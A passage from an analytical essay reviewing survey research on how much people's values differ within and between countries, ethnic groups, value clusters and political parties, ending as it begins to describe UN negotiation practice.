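Taras and colleagues also grouped the samples by occupation, age and sex. Seven occupational categories explained about half of the variance in power distance, far more than 32 countries did. Occupation also explained more of the variance in individualism than country did, but less of the variance in masculinity (12.8% against 18.5%). Age and sex explained little of the variance.

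It is harder to accept their claim that economic freedom, corruption or crime explains differences in values better than country does. They rely partly on a test statistic, F, which is lower, all else equal, for groupings with more categories, and the grouping by country has the most. Merging countries into a few classes, such as free and unfree, also cannot explain more of the variation than the separate countries do in the same data. Yet economic freedom explained nearly 50% of the variation in power distance. This may be because countries' freedom scores changed over the decades, or because the analysis had already pooled some countries, for instance treating all the Arab ones as a single region. Neither explanation shows that economic freedom explains people's values better than nationality does.

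They illustrate their conclusion with a lawyer in Manhattan who may have more in common with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. That's a plausible guess about work-related values, but they had no data on individual lawyers. They also think their findings make Huntington's picture of civilizations extremely unlikely. But Hofstede's dimensions have little to do with God or sexual morality, where a follower of Huntington would expect to find the differences.

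Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed individuals' answers from three sources that measure values in different ways. Schwartz's own value survey covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. Representative samples totaling 42,359 people in 19 European countries responded to his short descriptions of a person. The World Values Survey covered another 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong.

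The between-country share of variation can be small because people in every country are divided over a value, or because hardly anyone anywhere rejects it. Fischer and Schwartz found that people nearly everywhere largely agree that values associated with autonomy, competence and good relations with others are highly important. In such a case, most of the variation lies within countries, but there is little variation overall. A finding that 80% of variation lies within countries therefore doesn't mean that four-fifths of the world's bitter disputes are domestic.

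If a culture is a system of shared meanings, people within a country should hold similar values, and people in different countries should hold different ones. Of all the values Fischer and Schwartz examined, only those concerned with conformity came close to this pattern. This is unsurprising, because conformity means doing what others expect and so depends on other people having expectations.

The values in these studies are also general. Two people can both rank kindness high and still disagree about abortion, as Appiah would predict. Small differences between countries on general values are therefore compatible with the enormous gap between Sweden and Indonesia.

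### Ethnic groups, values and civil war

People who speak of cultures often mean ethnic groups rather than countries. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) tests whether members of an ethnic group share values that set them apart from their compatriots. It uses World Values Survey and European Values Survey answers from 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2008. It starts from every question that the surveys classed as concerning norms, values or attitudes, about 800 in all. Its comparisons between countries use only the questions asked in at least 50 of them.

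Ethnicity did predict answers. In each country, Desmet and colleagues compared people of the same age, sex, education and income, and checked whether ethnic groups answered differently by more than chance would explain. They did on 43% of questions, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. The figure was 67% in South Asia and 17% in Latin America.

Desmet and colleagues found that, on average, only 1.2% of the variation in answers within a country lay between its ethnic groups. When they grouped people by country instead, 7.4% of the variation lay between countries, about six times as much. Even in India, where ethnic groups differ most, the ethnic share was below 7.4%. Grouping people by ethnicity instead of country would therefore describe their values only slightly more accurately on average, though the gain would be larger in India or Zambia than in Germany.

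Ethnically diverse countries were not more diverse in their values. Desmet and colleagues measured diversity of values by the chance that two random people from the same country give different answers to a random question. This chance ranged from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia. Across the 76 countries, its correlation with ethnic diversity was practically zero. Pakistan and Egypt have many ethnic groups but relatively uniform answers, while Germany and South Korea have few ethnic groups and very mixed answers.

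Some of these numbers depend on how researchers define a group. Nearly all Zambians in the survey were classed as black, so Desmet and colleagues sorted them by the 18 languages they spoke at home. In Venezuela everyone reported speaking Spanish, so they used racial categories, the largest of which was "Colored (light)". Ethnicity may matter less to values in Latin America, or those categories may be poor markers of groups with a common way of life.

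F_ST can understate the difference between groups whose members disagree among themselves. Desmet and colleagues give the example of a question with four possible answers. Half of one group choose the first and half the second, while the other group splits evenly between the third and the fourth. You could tell which group anyone belongs to from their answer, yet F_ST is only 0.33, about half of what it would be if there were two answers and 90% of one group and 10% of the other chose the first. F_ST also treats any two different answers as equally far apart, so on a ten-point scale it counts 7 as being as far from 8 as from 1. Desmet and colleagues checked their results with a second index, based on the chi-squared statistic, that avoids the first problem, and it ranked countries almost identically. On yes/no questions, where the second problem doesn't arise, the ethnic share was again around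 1%.

They compare their finding to a dispute among geneticists. In 1972 Richard Lewontin showed that only a small part of human genetic variation lies between races, and questioned whether race was a valid concept. A. W. F. Edwards replied in 2003 that many small differences, taken together, can still be informative. His point also applies to values. If one country splits 60 to 40 on each of 100 questions, another splits 40 to 60, and each person's answers are unrelated to one another, two compatriots will disagree on about 48 questions and two people from different countries on about 52. But someone who counted how often a person sided with each country's majority could name her country correctly about 98% of the time. Real surveys contain less information than this because people's answers are related. Still, it can be easy to tell which country a person comes from even if she disagrees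 with her compatriots nearly as often as with foreigners.

The small differences in values between ethnic groups were also associated with civil war. Desmet and colleagues distinguished three possible sources of hostility. People may dislike those with different values, those from different ethnic groups, or only those from ethnic groups whose values differ from their own group's. *Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016), their summary for general readers, illustrates the third with two Ethiopian peoples, the Amhara and the Oromo, who would be hostile to each other only if the groups differed over how obedient children should be.

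Across countries, ethnic diversity by itself had no clear relation to civil war. Civil war was slightly less common in countries with more diverse values, and more common in countries where ethnicity and values overlapped more. In the average year, about 14% of the countries in the analysis were in a civil war. A country one standard deviation higher on overlap had a risk about 2.2 percentage points higher, an increase of about 15%. The published version, *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (2017), also found that governments provided public goods less well where overlap was greater.

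This is some of the best evidence that reinforcing cleavages are more dangerous than cross-cutting ones, but it has a problem with timing. The wars took place between 1945 and 1999, and the surveys began only in 1981, so in many cases fighting could have driven the groups' values apart, rather than differences in values leading to the fighting. Desmet and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the questions whose spread of answers had stayed stable over time, and then using only people born before 1950 and wars after 1970. The link with overlap remained, at 10% and 13%. These checks make it less likely that war explains the whole result, though war may still have affected the values people reported afterward. The study also compares ethnic groups under one government, so it does not show whether war between two countries becomes more likely when their people differ more in values.

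### The case for national culture

In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend the nation as a unit for studying culture. They accept that individuals within a nation vary a great deal, but argue that culture is collective by definition, so counting differences between individuals measures something else. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that draws people towards the nation's central tendency as they grow up. Religion, class and region pull on people too, but in the authors' view these subcultures remain within the nation's orbit.

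They support this with several analyses of the World Values Survey. When they plotted individuals, people formed concentric circles around their nation's average. When they averaged the answers of people in the same town or region, nations accounted for most of the variation among those averages. Various groups within five large countries also clustered by nation. They found that ethnic, linguistic and religious groups and the usual social categories added almost nothing to what nationality explained.

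The result for towns relies on what they call the "miracle of aggregation". When we average many answers, random errors and personal quirks cancel out and the common tendency remains. Suppose we divided our two countries, with 60% and 40% approval, into towns of 100 people, with each country's supporters and opponents spread at random. Chance differences between towns in the same country would have a variance of 0.24 ÷ 100, or 0.0024, while the variance between the countries would still be 0.01. The between-country share of the variation among towns would therefore be 0.01 ÷ 0.0124, or about 81%, compared with 4% among individuals. Individual opinions would be unchanged, and two people picked at random from the same town would still disagree 48% of the time.

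So the averages contain less disagreement partly because averaging removes it. Some of what it removes is noise, but it also removes considered minority views. If culture is defined as whatever remains after averaging, no amount of dissent can count as evidence against a national culture. Mead's assumption of unconscious consistency raised the same problem.

Akaliyski and colleagues found that nations account for most of the variation among towns, so disagreement within countries must be mostly among residents of the same town rather than between towns. If supporters and opponents lived apart, with 60% of the towns in the first country unanimously in favour and the rest unanimously against, and the proportions reversed in the second, averaging by town would remove no variation. The between-country share among towns would still be 4%. The finding therefore counts against the idea that every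 country consists of a liberal territory and a conservative one, but it doesn't show that people in the same town agree.

The concentric circles are weaker evidence that something pulls people toward the average, because any set of answers that has one peak and thins out on all sides will form circles around its average. A better test would be to follow people who move from one country to another and see whether their values change too. But the circles do suggest that people have not split into two separate camps on the plotted dimensions, since two camps would appear as two clumps with a gap near the average.

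The best evidence for their view comes from the groups within countries. Highly educated people and devout people stayed close to their compatriots. If education or religion made people think alike regardless of nationality, these groups should have been close to their counterparts in other countries instead. The survey by Evans and colleagues fits this, since few Swedish Christians condemn abortion but most Brazilians with no religion do. Something about living in Sweden or Brazil affects religious and secular people alike, and critics who treat national borders as culturally unimportant have trouble explaining it.

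The claim that other groupings add almost nothing needs more care, because nationality and religion overlap. Nearly all Indonesians in a survey will be Muslim, and hardly any Swedes will be. A researcher who enters nationality into a statistical model first will attribute to it everything the two explain together, and attribute to religion only what it explains within countries. That amount can be small even if religion is a large part of why the countries differ.

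Taras and colleagues found that nationality explained only about a fifth of the variation among averages, whereas Akaliyski and colleagues found that it explained most of the variation. They measured different values and used different surveys, but they also averaged over different groups of people. A town includes lawyers, labourers and pensioners, so averaging by town mixes the occupations and hides any difference between them. The samples that Taras and colleagues collected often came from a single occupation, which kept those differences visible. The differences that remain after averaging therefore depend on how the researcher groups people.

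Defenders of national culture have since attributed the disagreement to a difference between two kinds of research. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, separate the psychologists who study how culture shapes individual minds from the tradition, founded by Hofstede, that compares societies. Hofstede had answered his critics similarly, insisting that his scores apply only to nations. The separation is reasonable. A country's average opinion may explain a good deal about why its divorce laws are stricter than another's, even though it is a poor guide to what any particular citizen thinks. Applying what is true of the average to the person is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Many people who used Hofstede's scores made this mistake, although he had warned against it.

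### Culture in institutions

Schwartz found wide agreement on values across countries but kept the concept of national culture. In later work he argued that a society's culture lies outside the minds of its members, in the values that underlie its institutions. People experience it as pressure. Someone who attends a school that rewards obedience, and then takes a job where nobody contradicts the manager, is expected to defer whether she shares that expectation or resents it. On this view, compatriots differ because they react to the same pressure in different ways. The average of their answers is a useful though indirect sign of that pressure, because personal reactions roughly cancel out and the common influence remains.

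Schwartz's account resembles Patten's, in which people share a culture because the same institutions formed them. It also explains why travellers report a strong impression of difference even though only a few percent of the variation in personal values is between countries. They notice how schools, offices and families work, and a questionnaire about personal values would not measure most of that.

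Schwartz's account is less useful for finding out what people think is right, because institutions and opinions can differ. In Poland, for example, the abortion law is stricter than most people's moral views. If Polish culture lies in the law, most Poles disagree with their own culture on this question, and if it lies in average opinion, the law misrepresents it. Schwartz could reply that the law is only one institution and that we have to look at all of them together. But institutions often preserve the views of people who held power when they were set up, so by studying them we learn what a country's citizens have to live with, and much less about what they would choose.

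### Noise in the answers

Survey respondents misread questions, answer carelessly out of boredom, or pick 6 on a day when they might as well have picked 8. On a numerical scale, these errors widen the spread of individual answers but largely cancel out in the average of a thousand people. Nearly all of the noise therefore counts as within-country variance, which makes the between-country share look too low.

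Suppose a survey puts 10% of the variance between countries and 90% within them, and half of the within-country variance is noise. Without the noise, 10 points would remain between countries and 45 within them, so the between-country share would be 18%. Noise could therefore easily have cut the share by nearly half, but it could hardly have reversed the result. For countries to account for more than half of the real variation, noise would have to make up more than 80 of the 90 points, and then the answers would be close to worthless.

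Noise works differently on yes/no questions, because random answers pull every country's average towards 50%. If three in ten people in the earlier example's countries, with 90% and 10% approval, answered by tossing a coin, the survey would report 78% and 22%, and the between-country share would fall from 64% to 31%. A bigger sample would not help, because the averages themselves are wrong.

Researchers can distinguish noise from conviction by asking the same people again later. Someone who answered at random will often change her answer, while someone with a settled minority view usually won't. The World Values Survey questions new people in each wave, so it cannot make this distinction, which leaves the disagreement unresolved. Akaliyski and colleagues may be right that much individual variation is arbitrary, but aggregation alone cannot prove it, because averaging removes sincere dissent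 as effectively as it removes noise. Taras and colleagues did not correct their figures for unreliable measurement, because most of the studies they pooled had not reported how reliable their measures were.

### Whether a question means the same everywhere

Averaging more people's answers makes a country's score more precise, but it cannot remove an error that everyone in the country shares. If a translator turns "wrong" in a survey statement into a word closer to "wicked", fewer people in that country will agree with the statement, and the whole shift will look like a difference in values.

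Even when a survey question is translated well, people in different countries may understand it differently. Respondents asked whether most people can be trusted may think of neighbours in one place and strangers in another. Bañez found that many people in Southeast Asia associate democracy with obedience to rulers, so a Malaysian and a Swede who both rate democracy 9 out of 10 may have different kinds of government in mind. Such differences in interpretation can make countries look more similar than they are just as easily as they can make them look more different.

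People in some countries avoid the ends of a rating scale, while people in others tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. Both habits can create false differences between countries. The reference-group effect can hide real ones, because people judge themselves against those around them. A Swede who is traditional by Swedish standards may give herself the same score as a Nigerian who is traditional by Nigerian standards, although their views are far apart. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for differences in how people use scales, and ruled out both as explanations of their results. That makes their finding of broad agreement more credible.

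Researchers test whether a set of questions works the same way in different countries, a property called measurement invariance. They check whether the same questions go together in each country and whether each question is equally closely related to the underlying value. Comparing averages requires a stricter condition, that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answer wherever they live. Questionnaires often fail this last test when dozens of countries are involved. A difference of a few points between two national averages may then come from the wording of the questions, though the failure doesn't show whether the estimated share of variation between countries is too high or too low.

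The effect of fear on survey answers is harder to test. Desmet and colleagues found that answers varied more in democracies than elsewhere (the correlation was 0.59) and were relatively uniform in Egypt and China. They suggest that diversity of values is a sign of a tolerant society. That may be true, but people in a dictatorship also have reason to give an interviewer the approved answer. If enough of them do, surveys will overstate agreement in the countries where dissent is most dangerous.

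### Disagreement without camps

The large within-country share of variation in values is weaker evidence that value conflicts run within societies than people who cite it often suppose. The share includes noise and individual quirks as well as disputes between organised groups, so it can be just as large in a society whose members differ in no particular pattern as in one with two hostile camps.

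In a country where half the people approve of abortion and half approve of gay marriage, the same people may approve of both, or approval of one may be unrelated to approval of the other. The variance on each question is 0.25 either way, and no comparison with other countries can distinguish the two cases.

Social categories don't reveal the camps either. In the analysis by Desmet and colleagues, a respondent's age, sex, education and income together explained on average 2.7% of the variation in answers within a country, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1%. Knowing that someone is a 50-year-old woman with a degree and a good income therefore tells us little about her answer to a typical question, and knowing her nationality also tells us little. If there are camps, they must show up in which opinions people tend to hold together, such as whether those who disapprove of abortion also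 want children to be obedient, and whether the same opinions go together in Turkey as in the United States.

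## Which values divide countries, and whether people divide along the same lines everywhere

Countries differ much more over sex and the family than over democracy, which is not what Huntington expected. Norris and Inglehart (2002), in *Islam & the West*, tested his claims about values with World Values Survey answers from 75 societies, collected between 1995 and 2001. They sorted the societies roughly according to Huntington's civilizations, using the largest religion in each. Nine had Muslim majorities, among them Egypt, Iran, Turkey and Bangladesh. They then compared average scores on scales from 0 to 100:

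| | Western societies | Muslim-majority societies |
|---|---|---|
| Support for democracy as an ideal | 86 | 87 |
| Approval of how democracies perform | 68 | 68 |
| Rejection of strong, unaccountable leaders | 61 | 61 |
| Rejection of religious leaders in politics | 62 | 39 |
| Support for gender equality | 82 | 55 |
| Acceptance of divorce | 60 | 35 |
| Acceptance of abortion | 48 | 25 |
| Acceptance of homosexuality | 53 | 12 |

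People in Western and Muslim-majority societies gave almost the same answers about representative government, except on religious leaders, although Huntington thought this subject set the West apart from the Islamic world most clearly. Views on religious leaders also divided other societies. Sub-Saharan Africans scored 40, about the same as people in Muslim-majority societies, while Central Europeans (62), people in Confucian societies (64) and the Japanese (66) rejected religious leaders at least as firmly as Westerners did. Norris and Inglehart concluded that the gulf between Islam and the West "involves Eros far more than Demos", meaning that it concerns gender and sexuality far more than democracy.

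The agreement on democracy may be partly verbal, because people in different cultures may understand the word differently, as Norris and Inglehart acknowledge. Bañez's results from Southeast Asia give serious reason to worry about this.

The gap over sex and gender also owes less to Islam than it appears from the table. Norris and Inglehart repeated the comparison after adjusting for each country's development and political freedom, and for each person's age, sex, education, income and strength of religious belief. The gap on gender equality between the West and Muslim-majority societies fell from 27 points to about 8. With the same adjustments, Orthodox societies were 9 points below the West and Japan was 14 points below. On divorce, the remaining gap between the West and Muslim-majority societies was only a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. On homosexuality it was nearly two points,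 but the gap was larger for Orthodox and Confucian societies. Huntington could fairly object that strong religious belief is part of what makes a civilization distinctive, so adjusting for it removes some of what he was describing, but this objection doesn't apply to the adjustments for poverty or schooling.

### Countries moving apart

Norris and Inglehart also found that the gap was usually narrowest among the oldest people. Younger Westerners were more liberal than older Westerners, while younger people in Muslim-majority societies were not more liberal than their elders. These age differences are indirect evidence of change, because they show change only if people keep the values they grew up with.

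Between 1981 and 2022, the World Values Survey asked the same 40 value questions in every wave. Across the 76 countries that took part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents in all, national averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression. The spread of national averages (their standard deviation) grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

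Most of the divergence came from rich Western countries becoming more permissive while averages in Asia and Africa stayed much the same. Wealth alone does not explain this. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Values have also become more similar within regions, so a country's location now predicts its values better than it did in the 1980s.

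This pattern is closer to Huntington's prediction than to the hope that trade and television would give everyone the same values. But the divergence has slowed. In 33 countries surveyed in each of the three decades to 2020, values moved further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, and no further in the 2010s.

These are all trends in averages. Disagreement within countries has increased in some places and decreased in others, with no general direction. Countries whose citizens agree with one another tend to differ most from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians largely agree on permissive values, while people in China and Ghana largely agree on different ones. South Africa and India are more divided internally and closer to the world's middle. This is partly arithmetic, because if 95% of a country gives the same answer, its average has to be near one end of the scale.

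### Two questions in the same survey

How much a value seems to divide countries can depend on the question. Pew Research Center found that 5% of Germans and 93% of Indonesians call homosexuality morally wrong. In all 25 countries of the same survey, at least half of adults say extramarital affairs are morally unacceptable, according to Catholic World Report's *Pew report examines how people rate fellow citizens’ morals*. Germany is one of the most lenient countries, at 55%, and Indonesia one of the strictest, at 92%.

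If we weight Germany and Indonesia equally, differences between the two countries account for about 77% of the variation in answers about homosexuality, but only about 18% of the variation in answers about affairs. Someone could therefore use the same interviews to argue that values are national or that they aren't, depending on which question they chose.

A country's views can also change quickly. MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong* reports that the share who hold this view fell from 62% in 2013 to 49%. A 2013 description of "South African values" on this subject would now misstate the majority view.

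### Sorting people by their answers

None of this shows whether a Swedish conservative and an Indonesian conservative hold the same opinions. To find out, researchers have to group people by their answers and then look at where each group's members live.

Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, pooled 61,299 people from 33 countries, including Russia, Turkey and Israel, who had responded to Schwartz's 21 descriptions of a person in the European Social Survey. They subtracted each person's average score from her answers, so that the results showed which values she ranked above others, not how high she tended to score everything. They then used latent class analysis, which assumes that everyone belongs to one of several hidden types, each with its own typical answers, and estimates the types that best account for the data. They added types until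 another one no longer improved the fit, which gave them six.

One type, 10% of Europeans, values both openness to change and concern for others. Another 15% put concern for others further above success and power than any other type does, but lean slightly towards tradition and security. Two types, together about a third of the population, prefer tradition and security more clearly. Another 5% want excitement and success. The largest type, at 38%, hardly ranks any value above the rest, so many people are not on a side.

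People of all six types live in all 33 countries, but in very different proportions. The type most concerned with others makes up 36% of the French and 4% of Russians. That type and the open and caring type together make up 45% of people in the Nordic countries, 41% in Western Europe, 16% in the Mediterranean countries and 12% in the post-communist ones.

Magun and colleagues made one classification for the whole of Europe and did not check whether each country taken alone would produce the same six types. Their results therefore don't show that Europeans have the same six factions everywhere. Dividing Europeans into tall, medium and short would also put people from every country in all three groups. Some of the six types are barely present in some countries. In Turkey, three of them each make up only 1% or 2% of the population.

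*Political Cultures* (Blaydes and Grimmer, 2019) extends the idea to the world. Its statistical model treats each country as a mixture of subcultures that cross national borders, and uses the mixture to measure how much consensus a country has. Suppose there were only two subcultures, and 90% of people in the first and 10% in the second disapproved of abortion. In a country where 80% of people belonged to the first, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%, would disapprove. In a country where 30% belonged to it, 34% would. The countries would differ by 40 points even though each subculture had the same disapproval rate in both.

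Blaydes and Grimmer found that consensus varies widely between countries and regions. But they cannot show that the subcultures are the same everywhere, because their model assumes it. The assumption is also doubtful for groups we can observe directly. Christians in Sweden and Spain have different views on abortion, as do people without a religion in Sweden and Brazil.

### Splitting a country in two

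Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, whose earlier work compared ethnic groups, have since developed a method that makes no assumption about shared subcultures. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), in *Endogenous Partitions*, ask how each of 81 countries would divide if its people joined whichever group had values closest to their own. They analyse each country separately:

1. They select the survey questions about values whose answers have an order, such as "never justifiable" to "always justifiable", and rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1. This gives them about 190 questions per country.
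2. They compress the answers with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted combination of questions that captures the most variation in the country. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and is uncorrelated with the first. With two components, each person becomes a point on a plane.
3. They measure disagreement between two people by the squared distance between their points, and average it over all pairs in the country.
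4. An algorithm called k-means starts from two random centres and assigns each person to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its group and reassigns people, and repeats this until nobody is nearer to the other group's centre.
5. The result can depend on where the centres started, so they run the algorithm 1,000 times and keep the split that leaves the least disagreement within the groups.
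6. They calculate the reduction in disagreement, which is the total minus what remains within the groups, divided by the total.

Suppose four people have positions of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 on a single component. Their average is 0.5, and their average squared distance from it is 0.17. If we put the first two in one group and the last two in another, each person is 0.1 from their group's average, so the average squared distance falls to 0.01, a reduction of 0.16 ÷ 0.17, or 94%. (Averaging over pairs of people, as Desmet and colleagues do, doubles both 0.17 and 0.01, which doesn't change the percentage.) This percentage is the usual between-group share of variance, except that the algorithm chooses the groups to make it as large as possible.

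With two components, splitting a country by values reduced disagreement by 41.5% on average. Sorting people by religion reduced it by 13.4%, by political party 9.0%, by ethnicity 3.4% and by gender 1.3%. Desmet and colleagues conclude that identity is a poor guide for people seeking others who share their values. That seems right, but the comparison favors the split by values, because the algorithm looks for the best possible split, while gender and ethnicity are not chosen to reduce disagreement.

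K-means will split any population in two, including one without separate camps, so a reduction of 41.5% doesn't by itself show that two camps exist. If people's positions on a single component form a bell curve, cutting the curve at its average reduces disagreement by 2/π, or about 64%. Desmet and colleagues found an average reduction of 68% on the first component alone, which is only slightly more. In most countries, the two groups could therefore be halves of a continuum, with many people close to the dividing line. Chile and Colombia may have separate groups, because their reductions on the first component were about 86%, more than the 75% that a perfectly flat spread of opinion would give.

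Knowing which side of the split someone is on also tells you little about the rest of their values. When Desmet and colleagues kept 75 components, which preserve nearly all the information in the answers, two people in the same group disagreed only 6.8% less than two random people from the same country in Germany, 4.4% less in China and 11.1% less in Colombia.

### Whether the groups match

The two groups do differ over some of the same subjects in many countries. Religion, homosexuality and abortion tend to separate them, while the importance of family hardly does so anywhere. Beyond that, the dividing lines vary:

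- In the United States, the groups differ over religion, abortion and homosexuality, and also over immigration and how far government should be responsible for people.
- In South Korea they differ over belief in heaven and attendance at services, but are very similar on everything else.
- In Nigeria they differ over confidence in the government. Nearly everyone in both groups belongs to a religion.
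- In China they differ over whether most people can be trusted, as well as over abortion and homosexuality.

A religious South Korean and a religious American may therefore agree about God but not about immigration. In Nigeria, the opposing sides do not differ in religious belief at all.

The two American groups are also the furthest apart politically. When people placed themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right, the average difference between the American groups was 2.14 points, the largest of any country, compared with a mean of 0.65 across the 81 countries. UCLA Anderson Review's *Cultural Polarization Isn’t New — But Its Alignment With Political Divisions Is* reports that the gap between the American groups on religion, abortion and homosexuality was more than double the world average. People who assume that value conflicts around the world resemble America's are generalising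 from an extreme case.

As a check on their method, Desmet and colleagues also pooled respondents from the United States, China and Zimbabwe and used an algorithm to sort them into three groups without data on their nationalities. The groups largely matched the three countries. One contained 96.5% of the Chinese, another 98.2% of the Zimbabweans and the third 79.5% of the Americans. When Desmet and colleagues allowed a fourth group, the algorithm typically split the Americans. The test also bears directly on whether sides match across borders, because conservatives from the three countries might have been grouped together if they had shared a distinctive set of values.

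This is strong evidence against global camps. It is compatible with the small between-country shares found for single questions, because many small differences add up. But the three countries differ greatly in wealth, religion and politics, and people from neighbouring countries would probably mix more. Even among these three, 18.2% of the Americans fell in the Zimbabwean group, meaning they were closer to the typical Zimbabwean than to the typical American.

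Political history can have the same effect within one nation. In a 1997 survey of Germany, the algorithm put 76.7% of East Germans in one of its two groups. East and West Germans shared a language and centuries of history, and differed mostly over politics and institutions.

### Cultural conservatives who want more government

Americans tend to expect someone who opposes abortion to favour low taxes and free markets as well. If people everywhere combined their opinions this way, conservatives in different countries would agree on a lot. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) checked whether people do combine them this way, using World Values Survey answers collected from 325,802 people in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014.

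The study used three measures of cultural attitudes (sexual morality, immigration and whether women should have equal access to jobs) and two of economic attitudes (social welfare and private ownership of business). Within each nation, it calculated the correlation between each cultural measure and each economic one, giving six correlations per nation. A positive correlation means that culturally right-wing people also tend to be economically right-wing.

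The correlation was clearly positive in only 7% to 21% of nations, depending on the pair, and clearly negative in 34% to 58%. For example, opponents of immigration were more likely than others to favour government ownership of business in 58% of the nations with data, and less likely in 7%.

Malka and colleagues call the more common combination "protection–freedom". A person who wants security may want both traditional morals and a state that provides jobs and welfare, because both offer protection. Someone who feels secure may prefer to do without either. Poorer people also tend to be more traditional about morals and more in favour of redistribution. The familiar right–left combination depends on politicians and journalists presenting free markets and traditional morals as a package, which people who pay little attention to politics often don't hear. Protection–freedom was indeed more common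 among people with little interest in politics, as well as in post-communist, poorer and more traditional nations.

The correlations were weak, averaging between −0.01 and −0.06, partly because the measures were crude. The two questions in the welfare measure, for instance, had an average correlation of only 0.22. Random error of this kind shrinks correlations towards zero but does not normally turn positive ones negative. The safest conclusion is that in most countries you can predict almost nothing about a person's economic views from her moral views, and that where the two are related, the relationship is more often the reverse of what an American would guess.

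This is evidence against people everywhere holding the same packages of opinions, but people in different countries can still take the same side on a single issue. A churchgoer in a post-communist country and one in Texas may agree about abortion but disagree about who should own the railways. The packages are also more alike among Western countries. Enke (2020) found that people's policy views there go together "in a strikingly similar fashion". He attributes this partly to moral universalism, meaning how far people extend the same altruism and trust to strangers as to those close to them. So a French left-winger probably has a fairly close counterpart in Canada and a less obvious one in Nigeria.

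### Measuring how far two divisions cross-cut

The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed a simple measure of cross-cutting in 1970. For any two divisions in a society, it is the share of all possible pairs of people who are in the same group on one division but in different groups on the other.

Imagine 100 voters, half of them religious and half secular, who support two equally large parties, A and B. There are 4,950 possible pairs.

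| Religious voters for A / for B | Secular voters for A / for B | Together on one, apart on the other | Apart on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 2,500 pairs (51%) | 1,250 pairs (25%) |
| 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 1,600 pairs (32%) | 1,700 pairs (34%) |
| 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 0 pairs | 2,500 pairs (51%) |

In the middle row, the 40 religious supporters of A and the 10 religious supporters of B form 400 pairs who share a religious outlook but not a party. Secular voters form another 400 such pairs. Another 800 pairs share a party but not a religious outlook, for a total of 1,600.

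In all three rows, 2,500 pairs disagree about religion. Nobody has become more or less devout from one row to the next, but the number of pairs who disagree on both issues has doubled.

The measure also works when one of the divisions is between countries. For a yes/no question in two countries of equal size, it equals ½ × (1 − gap²), where the gap is the difference between the proportions who say yes. Between Germany and Indonesia, cross-cutting is 11% on homosexuality and 43% on extramarital affairs. The maximum is 50%, which occurs whenever the same proportion says yes in both countries. This includes cases where everyone in both countries agrees, since any two people from different countries then share an opinion. A high figure therefore shows that opinions do not divide along national lines, but we have to look at the opinions themselves to see whether there is any conflict.

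### When parties line up with values

The United States has moved roughly from the top row of the table towards the middle one. In *Latent Polarization*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2025) found that the division between the country's two value groups has been large and fairly stable for forty years, while the voters of the two parties have moved apart since the 1990s. In the 2023 version of the paper, party accounted for less than 5% of disagreement over values before 2000 and around 15% in the decade to 2017.

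In the early 1980s, the average Democrat and the average Republican had nearly the same values. By 2017 the average Republican was at the centre of the more religious of the two groups, which contains about two-thirds of Americans. The average Democrat had moved towards the secular group but remained more moderate than its typical member, as one would expect of a party that needs about half the vote. UC3Nomics' *Understanding Social Divisions in the United States* reports that in 1981 the algorithm found a second stable way to split the country, over economics and institutions, which had disappeared by the mid-1990s.

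In a talk summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Polarization in the United States Reconsidered*, Desmet suggested that politicians discovered which values could mobilise voters, which would mean the parties moved to fit existing divisions. But the survey interviewed different people each time, so it cannot show whether individual voters changed parties to suit their values or changed their values to suit their party. Malka and colleagues' work gives some reason to suspect that voters also changed their values, since the people who follow politics are the ones who tend to adopt the package of views their side offers. The overall distribution of values could stay the same even if many individuals moved in opposite directions.

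Whichever came first, the consequence for ordinary voters is similar. In 1981, a religious American had a good chance of sharing a party with secular people, which would give them a reason to cooperate. That chance is now smaller, and losing an election is more likely to feel like a defeat for one's morals as well as one's party. Where ethnic divisions followed this reinforcing pattern, the risk of civil war was higher, but nobody has shown that party divisions carry the same risk.

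The overlap is still far from complete, because about 85% of Americans' disagreement over values is within parties, compared with about 91% in the average country. Parties became more distinct in their values in about a fifth of the 63 countries with enough surveys to show a trend and less distinct in only 3%, with no clear change in the rest. A conservative therefore cannot find like-minded people abroad just by looking for the party with the corresponding name.

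## Alliances across cultures in international negotiations

The long record of negotiations at the United Nations helps show whether people who share values across borders also work together. Since the early 1990s, governments from very different cultures have repeatedly taken the same side there in disputes over abortion, the family and sexual orientation. It is harder to tell how far shared values explain these alliances, because diplomats speak for governments, which have other things to bargain over.

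### How delegates negotiate a text

UN conferences usually adopt their final documents by consensus, meaning that nobody insists on a vote. A committee drafts the document beforehand, and delegates put square brackets around any words that some government won't accept. For example, a draft might promise help to "families [in all their forms]". Before the delegates can adopt that paragraph, they have to delete the bracketed words, accept them or find vaguer ones.

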